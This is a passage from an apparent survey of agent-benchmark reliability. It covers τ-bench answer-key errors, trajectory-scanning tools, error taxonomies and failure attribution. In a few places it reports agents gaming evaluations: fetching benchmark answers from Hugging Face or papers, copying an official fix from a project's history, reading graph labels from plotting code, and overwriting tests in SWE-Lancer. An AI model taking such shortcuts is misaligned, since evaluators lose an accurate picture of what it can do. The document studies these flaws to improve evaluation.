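Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. The same errors carried over into the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, and Sierra corrected them in τ³-bench. Sierra's code repository lists more than 75 task fixes, which remove wrong expected actions, clarify instructions, repair impossible constraints and specify what the user should do if the first choice is unavailable. Sierra credits Anthropic with several of them. Yano and colleagues judged about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks invalid in the version they used, so errors may remain.

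Princeton's reliability project chose a simpler remedy and dropped the 24 airline tasks it had flagged as faulty.

τ-bench is not unusual in needing such repairs. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents in a computer's command line, changed 28 tasks in one update. In one of them, the instructions asked for a query in one database language while the tests expected the output of another. The Chinese model developer Z.AI had contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes.

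Model developers are well placed to find such errors because they run the benchmarks constantly. However, they have more reason to investigate a task their model fails unfairly than one it passes unfairly, so their corrections are likely to raise scores more often than lower them.

### What the corrections do to old scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original and the corrected tasks, without their safeguard. Each score is an average over three runs.

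| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last place on the original airline tasks to first on the corrected ones. With only 50 tasks, the gaps of about 6 or 7 points between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in both versions could be due to chance. GPT-5 trailed Qwen3 by 4 points on the original tasks but led it by 20 on the corrected ones, and that lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

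Adding a fixed number of points to an old airline score won't correct it, because correcting the errors raised GPT-5's score by about 34 points and Qwen3's by about 9. One likely reason for the difference is that when the answer key contradicts the policy, the agents that follow the policy most carefully lose the most points. Part of the gain may also come from the longer instructions in the corrected version, since a simulated user who knows which card to use is easier to serve.

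Dropping the faulty tasks has a similar effect. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard, 13 agents average 44% and the most accurate one reaches 58.8%. On the 26 tasks without known errors, the average is 62% and the highest score is 83.1%. The best agent's failure rate therefore drops from about two in five to about one in six.

Retail scores changed much less, so old retail results are more trustworthy. Still, Claude Sonnet 4's retail score rose by 9 points, which is larger than many published gaps between models.

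### Why the records show flaws that the code does not

Comparing an answer key with the policy reveals contradictions. But a benchmark's code and data cover only what its developers anticipated. Someone has to read the records of runs to see how a simulated user interprets an ambiguous sentence, whether a website has changed since the benchmark's release, or what shortcut an agent finds.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this on a large scale, running nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, too much for people to read. So they used Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce in which a language model searches trajectories for behaviour that the researcher describes in plain language. People then checked a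 sample of what Docent flagged.

On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions online, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent got the benchmark's own answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, or from a paper. The grader worked properly and the answers were correct, but the score was misleading because the agent had found the answer key instead of doing the research.

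The trajectories also showed that agents sometimes failed because of problems they didn't cause. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, agents got conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find the information. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

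The official τ-bench repository included a few-shot scaffold, which shows the agent several worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues discovered from the trajectories that some of these examples were actual benchmark tasks. By then they had already paid for the runs, and they excluded the results. Anyone could have found the leak by comparing the example file with the tasks, but apparently nobody had. It was easier to notice in a trajectory, where the examples and the task appear together.

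Developers need to read both the code and the trajectories, because trajectories can also fail to reveal flaws. The SWE-Lancer flaw leaves no trace until an agent overwrites the tests, so a developer who read only the trajectories of agents that left the tests alone would miss it. A shortcut can also leave little evidence even when the agent has access to it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave agents the correct solutions. The agents often ignored the solutions and worked on the task themselves, and some failed.

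### How much the airline errors hid

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the original τ-bench airline tasks using trajectories from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse, because both patterns suggest that the task is at fault. They read the trajectories from these tasks to develop a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault.

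GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied the rubric in Docent. For each failed run, the model received the full conversation, the policy and the answer key, and worked through these questions:

1. Did the agent follow the written policy?
2. Did it reasonably do what the user asked?
3. If so, does the answer key contradict the policy or the data that the tools returned, or do the instructions allow several reasonable interpretations?

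The model had to attribute a failure to the agent if the agent had broken the policy or ignored the user. The model also had to cite evidence from the trajectory for its verdict. Finally, Kirgis and colleagues checked every task themselves.

The same procedure caught errors by the simulated user. If an agent followed the policy and did what the user asked but still failed, the user might have asked for the wrong thing. In one task, the user confused the directions of two flights. In another, the user booked a new flight that the answer key did not include. In a third, the user cancelled a reservation instead of requesting a certificate. Kirgis and colleagues classed all three as ambiguous instructions because the wording had allowed the user to make these mistakes.

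Amazon's audit had missed two of these three tasks. This is consistent with such errors being hard to see before a conversation takes place, but three tasks are too few to be sure.

Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, so they conclude that the original benchmark understated this measure by nearly 50%. The idle agent's 38% is almost twice the original average, which shows that pass^5 on these tasks was a poor measure of useful reliability.

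Kirgis and colleagues raised the average by removing the faulty tasks, not by repairing them. If the 25 remaining tasks average 40.0% and all 50 average 20.8%, the removed tasks must average 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Agents almost never succeeded five times in a row on the removed half, so removing it was bound to nearly double the average. The pass^5 on a repaired benchmark would be 40% only if the repaired tasks were as difficult as the others.

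The search was also more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that agents nearly always failed, and their rubric stopped if a run had passed, so they could not find agents that passed by doing nothing or by issuing forbidden compensation. They were also less likely to notice an ambiguous instruction in an easy task than in a hard one.

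Still, faulty tasks probably did hide a large part of what the agents could do, even if "nearly 50%" is a rough estimate of how much. When Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of removing them, the average success rate of their three models rose from 49% to 70%.

### Automated scanners

Kirgis and colleagues wrote their rubric for a single benchmark. Mohl and colleagues tested whether a more general one would work on many. They started from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and picked items whose violation would be visible in a trajectory. From these they developed four scanners, prompts that have a language model look for one type of flaw:

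- Ground truth access means that the agent can get at the answer without doing the task.
- Tool failure means that a missing package, broken website or similar problem stops the agent.
- Answer format ambiguity means that the instructions don't say what form the answer should take, so a correct answer can fail.
- Guessing vulnerability means that the agent has a good chance of guessing the answer.

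The scanners run in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read trajectories from benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified, CORE-Bench, CVE-Bench and τ²-bench. Five people graded some of these trajectories on a scale from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether runs pass). Mohl and colleagues counted a grade of 2 or more as a flaw. Because flaws were rare, they had people check a larger share of the flagged trajectories than of the unflagged ones, then weighted the results to represent the whole test set.

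In the table, "found" is the share of real flaws that the scanner flagged (its sensitivity), and "correct" is the share of its flags that people confirmed (its precision).

| Flaw | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4: found / correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6: found / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 62 | 70% / 39% | 42% / 62% |
| Answer format ambiguity | 20 | 25% / 37% | 45% / 31% |
| Guessing vulnerability | 19 | 93% / 62% | 44% / 69% |
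| Tool failure | 10 | 74% / 16% | 17% / 12% |

GPT-5.4 found nearly all the guessable tasks, but only about one in six of its tool failure flags was correct. The tool failure results are very uncertain because there were only ten confirmed cases. Accepting a flag from either of the two models raised the share of format ambiguities found to 61%, but also produced more false alarms.

Accuracy also varied widely between benchmarks, although Mohl and colleagues had too few graded trajectories to measure it well for each one. Many errors occurred because the scanner lacked context about the benchmark's purpose. On CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to break into websites, the scanners flagged almost every run for accessing hidden information. On CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce published research, and installing missing software is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software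 as a tool failure, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized it as intended.

Conversations with a simulated user caused a different kind of confusion. In one τ²-bench retail run, the simulated customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the agent gave the order number. GPT-5.4 flagged this as a serious leak of the answer, apparently because it mistook the customer for the agent under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 distinguished the two roles and found no problem. Mohl and colleagues had not used any such conversations when developing the scanners.

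Despite these errors, the scanners found real flaws that would be hard to notice by reading a few random runs. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels in the resulting graph. Instead, it found the labels in the plotting program's code and never ran the programs. In a SWE-Bench Verified task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it, including the comments.

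The human grades are imperfect. Graders sometimes disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and on the test set they could see the scanners' verdicts. Seeing the verdicts may have made them more likely to agree with a flag, or less likely to look for flaws that both scanners had missed. The sensitivities in the table could therefore be too high.

Two other systems have an AI agent examine a benchmark's tasks and code. According to Mohl and colleagues, Auto Benchmark Audit covered 168 benchmarks and found more major problems when it could also read trajectories from some of them. BenchGuard examined two scientific benchmarks. Adding full trajectories on one of them raised the share of known flaws it found from 83.3% to 91.7% with one model, but the effect was inconsistent on the other, where it had only summaries of the runs. Both systems' results support reading trajectories alongside the code,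 and BenchGuard's suggest that summaries may leave out important evidence.

### How many trajectories to check

A developer who scans some trajectories and finds no flaws still can't be certain that there are none. Suppose a share p of all trajectories contain a flaw, and the grader, whether a person or a scanner, notices a flaw with probability s. Assume also that people check every flag, so that no false alarms remain. Each trajectory then produces a confirmed flaw with probability ps, and the probability of finding none in n trajectories is

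(1 − ps)ⁿ

To rule out a flaw rate of p with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps)

For a flaw rate p of 5% and a sensitivity s of 80%, ps is 0.04 and the formula gives 74 trajectories. With a sensitivity of 50%, ps is 0.025 and the formula gives 119. Mohl and colleagues round these to about 75 for human graders and 120 for scanners. A quick approximation is n ≈ 3/(ps).

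At the models' measured sensitivities, GPT-5.4 would need only 63 trajectories to rule out a 5% rate of guessable tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 would need 351 to rule out a 5% rate of tool failures. Ruling out a lower flaw rate also takes more trajectories. For a 2.5% rate and a sensitivity of 50%, the formula gives 239. Mohl and colleagues report 199, which corresponds to a rate of 3%.

The formula treats trajectories as independent, which they often aren't. If an airline task has a wrong answer key, all its runs have the same flaw, and ten runs of each of 12 tasks reveal little about the other 38. To find flawed tasks, a developer should draw each trajectory from a different task. With only 50 tasks, checking them all makes more sense.

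Even ruling out a 5% flaw rate would allow two faulty airline tasks out of 50, which could change a score by 4 points.

### Who checks the model that checks the grader

A language model used to look for errors in a grader can make mistakes too, so it needs its own evaluation, which may itself need to be checked. Reading very long trajectories several times is also expensive, and the same money could pay for more runs or more tasks.

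Kirgis and colleagues reply that trajectory analysis doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still analyse records well. The model also needs to read each trajectory only a few times. They expect developers to learn more from reading a few trajectories closely than from additional runs.

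The argument about cost is convincing for τ-bench, because more runs of a task with a wrong answer key would only have measured the wrong result more precisely.

The claim that reading is easier has less support. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24. But GPT-5 also flagged 12 tasks that they considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. If they had relied on GPT-5, they would have discarded 35 of the 50 tasks. The scanners built by Mohl and colleagues missed more than half the flaws in several categories, and the judges in Advani's study were poor at recognizing false claims of success. Newer models and better prompts will probably improve these results, since Mohl and colleagues did little to optimize their scanners.

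The method is useful because false alarms are easy to correct. Each flag points to a particular message or line in the answer key, which a person can check against the policy in a few minutes. Missed flaws are a bigger problem because nobody looks at the trajectories that the model has passed. A model can therefore find faulty tasks for people to review, but it shouldn't remove tasks by itself, and a scan that raises no flags is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

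Human review doesn't settle every case either. Of the 50 airline tasks, Amazon's researchers flagged 24 and Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25, but they agreed on only 20 of the 29 that at least one group had flagged. Their kappa over all 50 tasks was 0.64. Kirgis and colleagues published their verdict and the type of error for every task, so anyone who disagrees about a task can put it back and recalculate the scores.

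## Grouping an agent's errors automatically

Even on sound tasks, a success rate doesn't show a developer what to fix. Error analysis groups similar errors from many runs to identify the kinds of mistakes an agent makes. It might show that an agent often skips a policy check but rarely calls the wrong tool.

Researchers can write a list of error types in advance and assign each error to one of them, or they can collect errors from the agent's trajectories first and then group them into types. With a fixed list, they can compare agents and track one agent over time, but they may overlook errors the list doesn't cover. Types drawn from an agent's own runs fit that agent better. However, they can change with every analysis, which makes it hard to tell whether a new version makes fewer errors of a given type.

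### Fixed lists

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, is a widely used list of 14 ways in which systems of several cooperating agents fail. The failures fall into three groups: a badly specified system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Examples include repeating a step, losing the conversation history and ignoring another agent's input.

MAST's developers derived the modes from more than 200 tasks run on seven multi-agent systems, with six expert annotators. They refined the list by repeatedly testing whether annotators labelled the same runs the same way, and agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but annotators who helped settle the definitions will probably agree more often than newcomers would. An LLM judge using the finished list agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026).

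A list of failure modes made for one kind of system may not fit another. *Ask Your Advisor* used MAST to classify failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model. In software repair, the agents often ignored the advice, but on τ²-bench such failures between agents were less common. An ordinary τ-bench run has only one agent, so several MAST modes can't occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep information private. Some of their failures had no counterpart in MAST, and three of MAST's modes never arose.

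*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could apply a fixed list of error categories by themselves. Four experts marked 841 errors in 148 trajectories from web research and software repair. They used more than 20 categories, which cover reasoning, planning and technical faults such as rate limits. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total. Each model then received a whole trajectory and had to report every error with its step and category.

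Even the best of the eight 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the step and the category right only 18% of the time in research and 5% in software repair. Three of the models could not process the software trajectories because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) from the company Deepchecks repeated the test with newer models. They also built a system that judges each step separately and adds a few checks of the whole run. The table gives results for research, then software repair.

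| Judge | Category (F1) | Step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trajectory | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trajectory | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.29 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.64 |

When GPT-5.4 read the whole trajectory, it was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recognizing which kinds of error had occurred, but worse at finding them. Dividing the trajectory into steps therefore helped far more than using a newer model. However, the last two columns favor cautious judges. Madvil and colleagues define them as the share of reported errors that were correct, so missed errors don't lower the score.

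The human labels are also inconsistent. TRAIL has separate categories for deviating from the goal and for not following instructions. Madvil and colleagues found a step where both labels were given to the same mistake, answering without using the search tool as planned. In another trajectory, the agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool's response in two steps and the model's call in the next two. A judge that applied one rule consistently would therefore lose points.

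### Categories that emerge from the runs

Fixed lists often begin as emergent categories. For *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators described each failure in their own words and merged related descriptions into categories. Once new trajectories revealed no new kinds of failure, they froze the categories and applied them to the remaining runs. According to Madvil and colleagues, the resulting nine categories cover 115 failed runs, including some from τ-bench.

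Other researchers generate a new list of error types for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) does this with a language model and argues that there is no single true list to discover. That seems right, because the best grouping depends on what the developer can change. An invented price and an invented flight number belong together if one instruction would prevent both, but not if the developer would have to fix two different tools.

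Even without a true list of categories, some groupings are better than others. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a model checks that each group's description fits every failure in the group and does not fit the most similar failures outside it. If the description fails this test, the group remains unresolved. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), people inspected the generated categories for duplicates, overlaps and categories that were too narrow.

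Developers can also do all of this by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends taking open-ended notes on each trajectory and then sorting them into five to ten themes, but says there is little evidence for the procedure. The author's early list of error categories omitted the failures that dominated the project, although public lists had related categories. It is therefore worth comparing a homemade list with a public one.

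### From missed grading notes to error types

Chong and colleagues automate the emergent approach for conversations with simulated users. They start from the grading notes that their LLM judge has already checked several times for each run. GPT-4.1 does the rest of the work:

1. The software collects every note that at least one judge run marked as incomplete, together with the judge's explanations.
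2. GPT-4.1 turns the explanations into a short name for the error, including the name of any tool involved. If all judge runs marked the note as incomplete, it uses only the first explanation. If they disagreed, it names an error for every explanation, and a further query picks the most common name.
3. GPT-4.1 sorts the names into as few clusters as it can while keeping errors with different tools apart. The prompt tells it to base the cluster labels mainly on the grading notes.

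The notes therefore limit which categories can emerge. An error that no note covers, such as an unwanted cancellation, never enters the analysis. GPT-4.1 also isn't given the trajectory in the second step, so it can't detect that an explanation is wrong.

### Two ways to fail the same task

Chong and colleagues illustrate the method with task 14 from τ²-bench's airline domain, which requires the agent to cancel a reservation and make a new one, among other things. GPT-4o-mini met 60% of the notes in 10 of its 20 runs with the non-expert user, and 40% in another 7. The judge was unanimous in all of these runs, which suggests that the agent consistently failed some part of the task. The trajectories showed that the main problem was the cancellation.

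In run 6, the agent didn't check the details of the existing flight, so it missed that the ticket was basic economy, which customers can't change. It also didn't cancel the old booking when it tried to reschedule, and the final payment was wrong.

In run 18, the agent invented a payment of $2,613, more than the actual cost. Because of this wrong amount, it never called the booking tool, and three more errors followed.

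A progress score would not show that these runs need different fixes. An instruction to check the fare class might have prevented the failure in run 6, while the agent in run 18 needed to take the price from the tool's results. But the categories can mislead too, because counting errors would make run 18 look like four separate problems rather than a chain with one cause. Tracing the chain back to that cause is a separate task from categorizing the errors.

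### Inconsistent agents and inconsistent judges

The agent behaves differently from run to run, and the judge may also give different verdicts on the same run. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and the judge reads each trajectory ten times to check one note:

| | Judge's verdicts on runs 1 to 5 | Judge's verdicts on runs 6 to 10 | Variance between agent runs | Variance between judge runs |
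|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent agent | 10 of 10 complete | 0 of 10 complete | 0.25 | 0 |
| Inconsistent judge | 5 of 10 complete | 5 of 10 complete | 0 | 0.25 |

If zᵣ is the share of judge runs that marked the note as complete in agent run r, then

total variance = variance of zᵣ across agent runs + average of zᵣ(1 − zᵣ)

In both cases, the total is 0.25 and half of the 100 verdicts are "complete". The developer needs the separate terms to tell whether to work on the agent or on the judge. In the second case, the agent may have done the same thing all ten times.

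Chong and colleagues separate variation between agent runs from disagreement between judge runs in their plots, where each agent run is a dot and the judge's disagreement is an error bar. But their error analysis mixes the two, because a single "incomplete" from the judge makes a note a candidate. Suppose the agent did what a note requires, and each judge run has an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking it as incomplete. With five judge runs, the majority vote is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, but the chance that the note becomes a candidate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten judge runs, that chance is 40%. Repeating the judge therefore makes the score more reliable but adds false candidates to the error analysis.

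For example, three of five judge runs accepted Mei Davis's "whichever saves more" as consent, so the agent passed that note by majority vote. Under the published algorithm, GPT-4.1 still has to name an error for all five explanations, including the three that found nothing wrong. The prompts don't offer "no error" as an answer, though the model might write it anyway. If it doesn't, the algorithm counts disagreement among the judge runs as an agent error.

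Such cases are still worth keeping. Davis's reply is a doubtful form of consent, and run 18, which contains an invented payment, was one of the two runs on which the judge's verdicts were most split. It would be safer to list split verdicts separately and have a person read them.

The agent may also miss a note because of the simulated user. Chong and colleagues checked 32 conversations and found that the simulated user had left out or violated part of its instructions in one of the 16 with the expert and two of the 16 with the non-expert. Their error analysis has no step for determining whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

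People also identified errors independently, and they disagreed with the software on 6% to 23% of notes, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Those percentages appear to include notes that the agent met, which had no error to identify. For GPT-4.1 on ToolSandbox, people and the software disagreed on about nine of 40 notes. If the agent did as well on these tasks as it did overall, it missed only four or five of the 40. The software may therefore be much less accurate on actual errors than the percentages suggest.

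### Checking the judge's explanations

The error names come from the judge's explanations, so it matters how often those explanations are right. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues tested this in *Counsel* (2026), using τ-bench's retail tasks and a coding benchmark. Two open-weight agents attempted the tasks, with Qwen3-235B playing the retail customers. Three LLM judges then examined every step, seeing only what had happened up to that point, and explained any error they found. One judge was also Qwen3-235B, and the other two were GPT-OSS-120B with high and low reasoning effort.

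Three data scientists read the full trajectories and rated each reported error. They could decide that the judge was right, that it had found the right step but explained the error badly, or that it should not have reported an error at all. Their agreement on a first batch of 15 trajectories was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. These are the combined results for both agents on τ-bench:

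| Judge | Reported errors | Right | Right step, poor explanation | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

For all three judges, about a quarter of the reports had the right step but a poor explanation. A developer who grouped errors by these explanations would put many real errors into the wrong category. With low effort, GPT-OSS-120B also reported more errors that didn't exist than errors it explained correctly.

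Qwen3-235B had the highest share of correct reports, but it correctly explained only 129 errors, compared with 217 for GPT-OSS-120B with high effort on the same runs. Nobody knows how many errors all three judges missed, because the annotators checked only what the judges had reported. Even with this limited check, the annotators took about 20 minutes to read one τ-bench trajectory.

These error rates don't apply directly to Chong and colleagues' method. Their judge only decides whether the agent met a given note, and it sees the finished conversation. The judges in Counsel had to look for any error, including unnecessary steps, without seeing what came next. But Pisupati and colleagues show that a judge can correctly detect that something went wrong and still misidentify what it was.

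### Putting the errors into the agent's instructions

A list of errors is useful if it helps the developer improve the agent. Chong and colleagues tried four ways of telling GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 about errors:

- Error insertion adds the identified errors to the agent's instructions unchanged.
- Human notes are versions that people have rewritten as advice, such as to check all requirements before changing a flight and to ask the user if anything is unclear.
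- HiTEC, an existing method, uses generic errors, such as a missing parameter, and then errors specific to each tool. It presents both in an artificial conversation before the task.
- A variant of HiTEC replaces the generic errors with the identified ones.

They tested these on five airline tasks, picked for their low scores, and on ToolSandbox. The table shows the change in MaxAUC@k, in points out of 100, first with the expert and then with the non-expert. MaxAUC@k rewards early progress in the best run of each task.

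| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini, airline | GPT-4.1, airline | GPT-4o-mini, ToolSandbox | GPT-4.1, ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error insertion | +5 / −2 | +2 / −6 | 0 / +1 | +1 / +1 |
| Human notes | −1 / +4 | +2 / +8 | +1 / +2 | +1 / +3 |
| HiTEC, generic errors | −4 / 0 | +3 / −6 | +2 / +5 | 0 / +3 |
| HiTEC, identified errors | +3 / +2 | −1 / +4 | +3 / +5 | +3 / +4 |

Chong and colleagues report peak gains for GPT-4.1 with human notes of 8% in MaxAUC@k on the airline tasks and 10% in MaxPPT@k, the best progress per turn, on ToolSandbox. Both gains were with the non-expert user and depended on people rewriting the errors. In the airline case, inserting the errors unchanged lowered the score by 6 points instead of raising it by 8.

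The results on ToolSandbox are mostly positive but small, as the agents already scored at least 90 there. The results on the airline tasks are mixed, and with only five tasks, a 40-point improvement on one would raise the average by 8 points. However, inserting the errors did raise GPT-4o-mini's mean progress over all runs of these tasks by 9 points.

A more serious problem is that the gains seem to have been measured on the same tasks that produced the errors. Task 14, the worked example in the error analysis, is one of the five airline tasks. On ToolSandbox, the scores without any remedy match those from the main experiment on all 37 tasks, so Chong and colleagues don't appear to have held out any tasks. The cluster labels are also based mainly on the grading notes, which contain the answer key. An agent that receives these labels may learn what scores well on a particular task rather than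 a skill it can use elsewhere.

The experiment therefore shows that an agent can sometimes do better on tasks whose errors it has been told about, but not that it would make fewer mistakes with new requests. Some of the advice could well transfer, since checking the requirements before changing a flight is useful for any traveller. A company whose customers keep making the same few requests might be satisfied with improving on those, but it would still have to check that the longer instructions don't make the agent worse at other tasks.

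Comparing the two versions of HiTEC provides the best evidence that the identified errors were useful, because the versions differ only in their list of errors. The version with the identified errors did better in six of the eight comparisons in the table, equally well in one and worse in one. Generic advice to be careful can't explain that advantage, but hints about the answer key could. To rule this out, researchers would have to identify errors on one set of tasks and test the new instructions on another.

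## Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the step and the party that caused a run to fail. A step is usually one message or one tool call. In one of Chong and colleagues' airline runs, for example, the step that caused the failure was an invented payment, which led to three more errors.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the counterfactual definition that most later research uses. The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ(t) is run τ with the mistake at step t corrected, then

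decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

The corrected run never took place, so the answer depends on what one assumes about the steps after the correction.

### Two runs that test the definition

Suppose an agent helps Mei Davis, who wants to know what a return and an exchange would each save her, and makes two errors:

1. The agent verifies her identity and looks up the order.
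2. It tells her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $46.41. The second sum should be $41.64.
3. Davis chooses the return.
4. The agent returns the water bottle but refunds a gift card instead of her credit card.

Either error alone is enough to fail the task. If everything else stays the same, correcting step 2 still leaves the wrong refund and correcting step 4 still leaves the wrong sum, so no step is decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that correcting a step also makes the later actions correct. Step 2 is then decisive, but a developer who fixed only the arithmetic would still have a failing agent. A third option is to correct the step and rerun the agent from there. If the agent then picks the wrong card half the time, step 2 is decisive in half of the reruns.

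Yusuf Rossi's run raises a different problem, because the agent could still have recovered. It offered him two keyboards without asking about the other item he wanted to exchange, but it could have asked at any time before it called the exchange tool. Asking in the offer would probably have made the run succeed, so under the counterfactual definition the offer caused the failure, not the tool call.

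Researchers at Microsoft use a stricter definition in *AgentRx*, where the critical step is the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In Rossi's run, that is the exchange call. This definition also excludes errors that the agent repaired. In one run that both groups labelled, Zhang, Yin and colleagues marked a failed attempt to use a web browser. The system recovered from that failure by switching to another tool, but it did not recover after it later made up a file path.

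### The first automatic methods

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, none of which has more than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive steps and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

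The researchers then had GPT-4o find the steps with three prompting strategies:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log, then names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

The table shows how often the model was right when it was not given the correct answer to the research question, first for the short runs and then for the Magentic-One runs.

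| Strategy | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% / 53.4% | 13.5% / 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% / 32.8% | 15.3% / 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% / 36.2% | 16.6% / 6.9% |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent responsible. All three strategies did worse than guessing at finding the exact step on the short runs, although step-by-step reading reached 25.5% accuracy when the model knew the correct answer.

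Small error rates compound in the other two strategies, step-by-step checking and binary search. A model that wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of getting past 29 correct steps without a false alarm. Binary search on 32 steps takes five decisions, so a model that gets each one right 80% of the time finds the step that caused the failure in 33% of runs (0.8⁵).

Current models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step that caused the failure in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones. The second figure seems to come from only 28 runs, 11 of them correct, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain.

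### Learning from replayed and planted errors

Training a model for this task takes far more labelled runs than three experts can produce. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated over 2,000 automatically. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1, given the correct solution, proposed a correction to the first step, and the system reran everything after it. If the run still failed, R1 tried the next step. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive step. R1 also corrupted random steps in successful runs, and if the altered run failed, the corrupted step became the label.

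The researchers used these runs to train an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Half the reward was for naming the right agent and half for getting close to the right step. A guess one step off earned 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps off earned 14%.

When it wasn't given the correct answer, the trained model found the step that caused the failure in 37.3% of the short Who&When runs and 20.7% of the long ones. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well, with 38.8% and 19.0%. The trained model had a clearer lead on new runs from its own dataset. On maths problems, for example, it scored 57.6% against 46.0%.

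The replayed labels may often be too early, because the system reran each correction only once. Suppose the real mistake is at step 6, and the agent would avoid it by itself in 20% of new attempts. A rerun from any of steps 1 to 5 then has a 20% chance of succeeding even if the correction was irrelevant. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds, which would put the label before the real mistake, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Several reruns with and without each correction would help identify these lucky successes, but would take much more computation.

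### Checking each step against constraints

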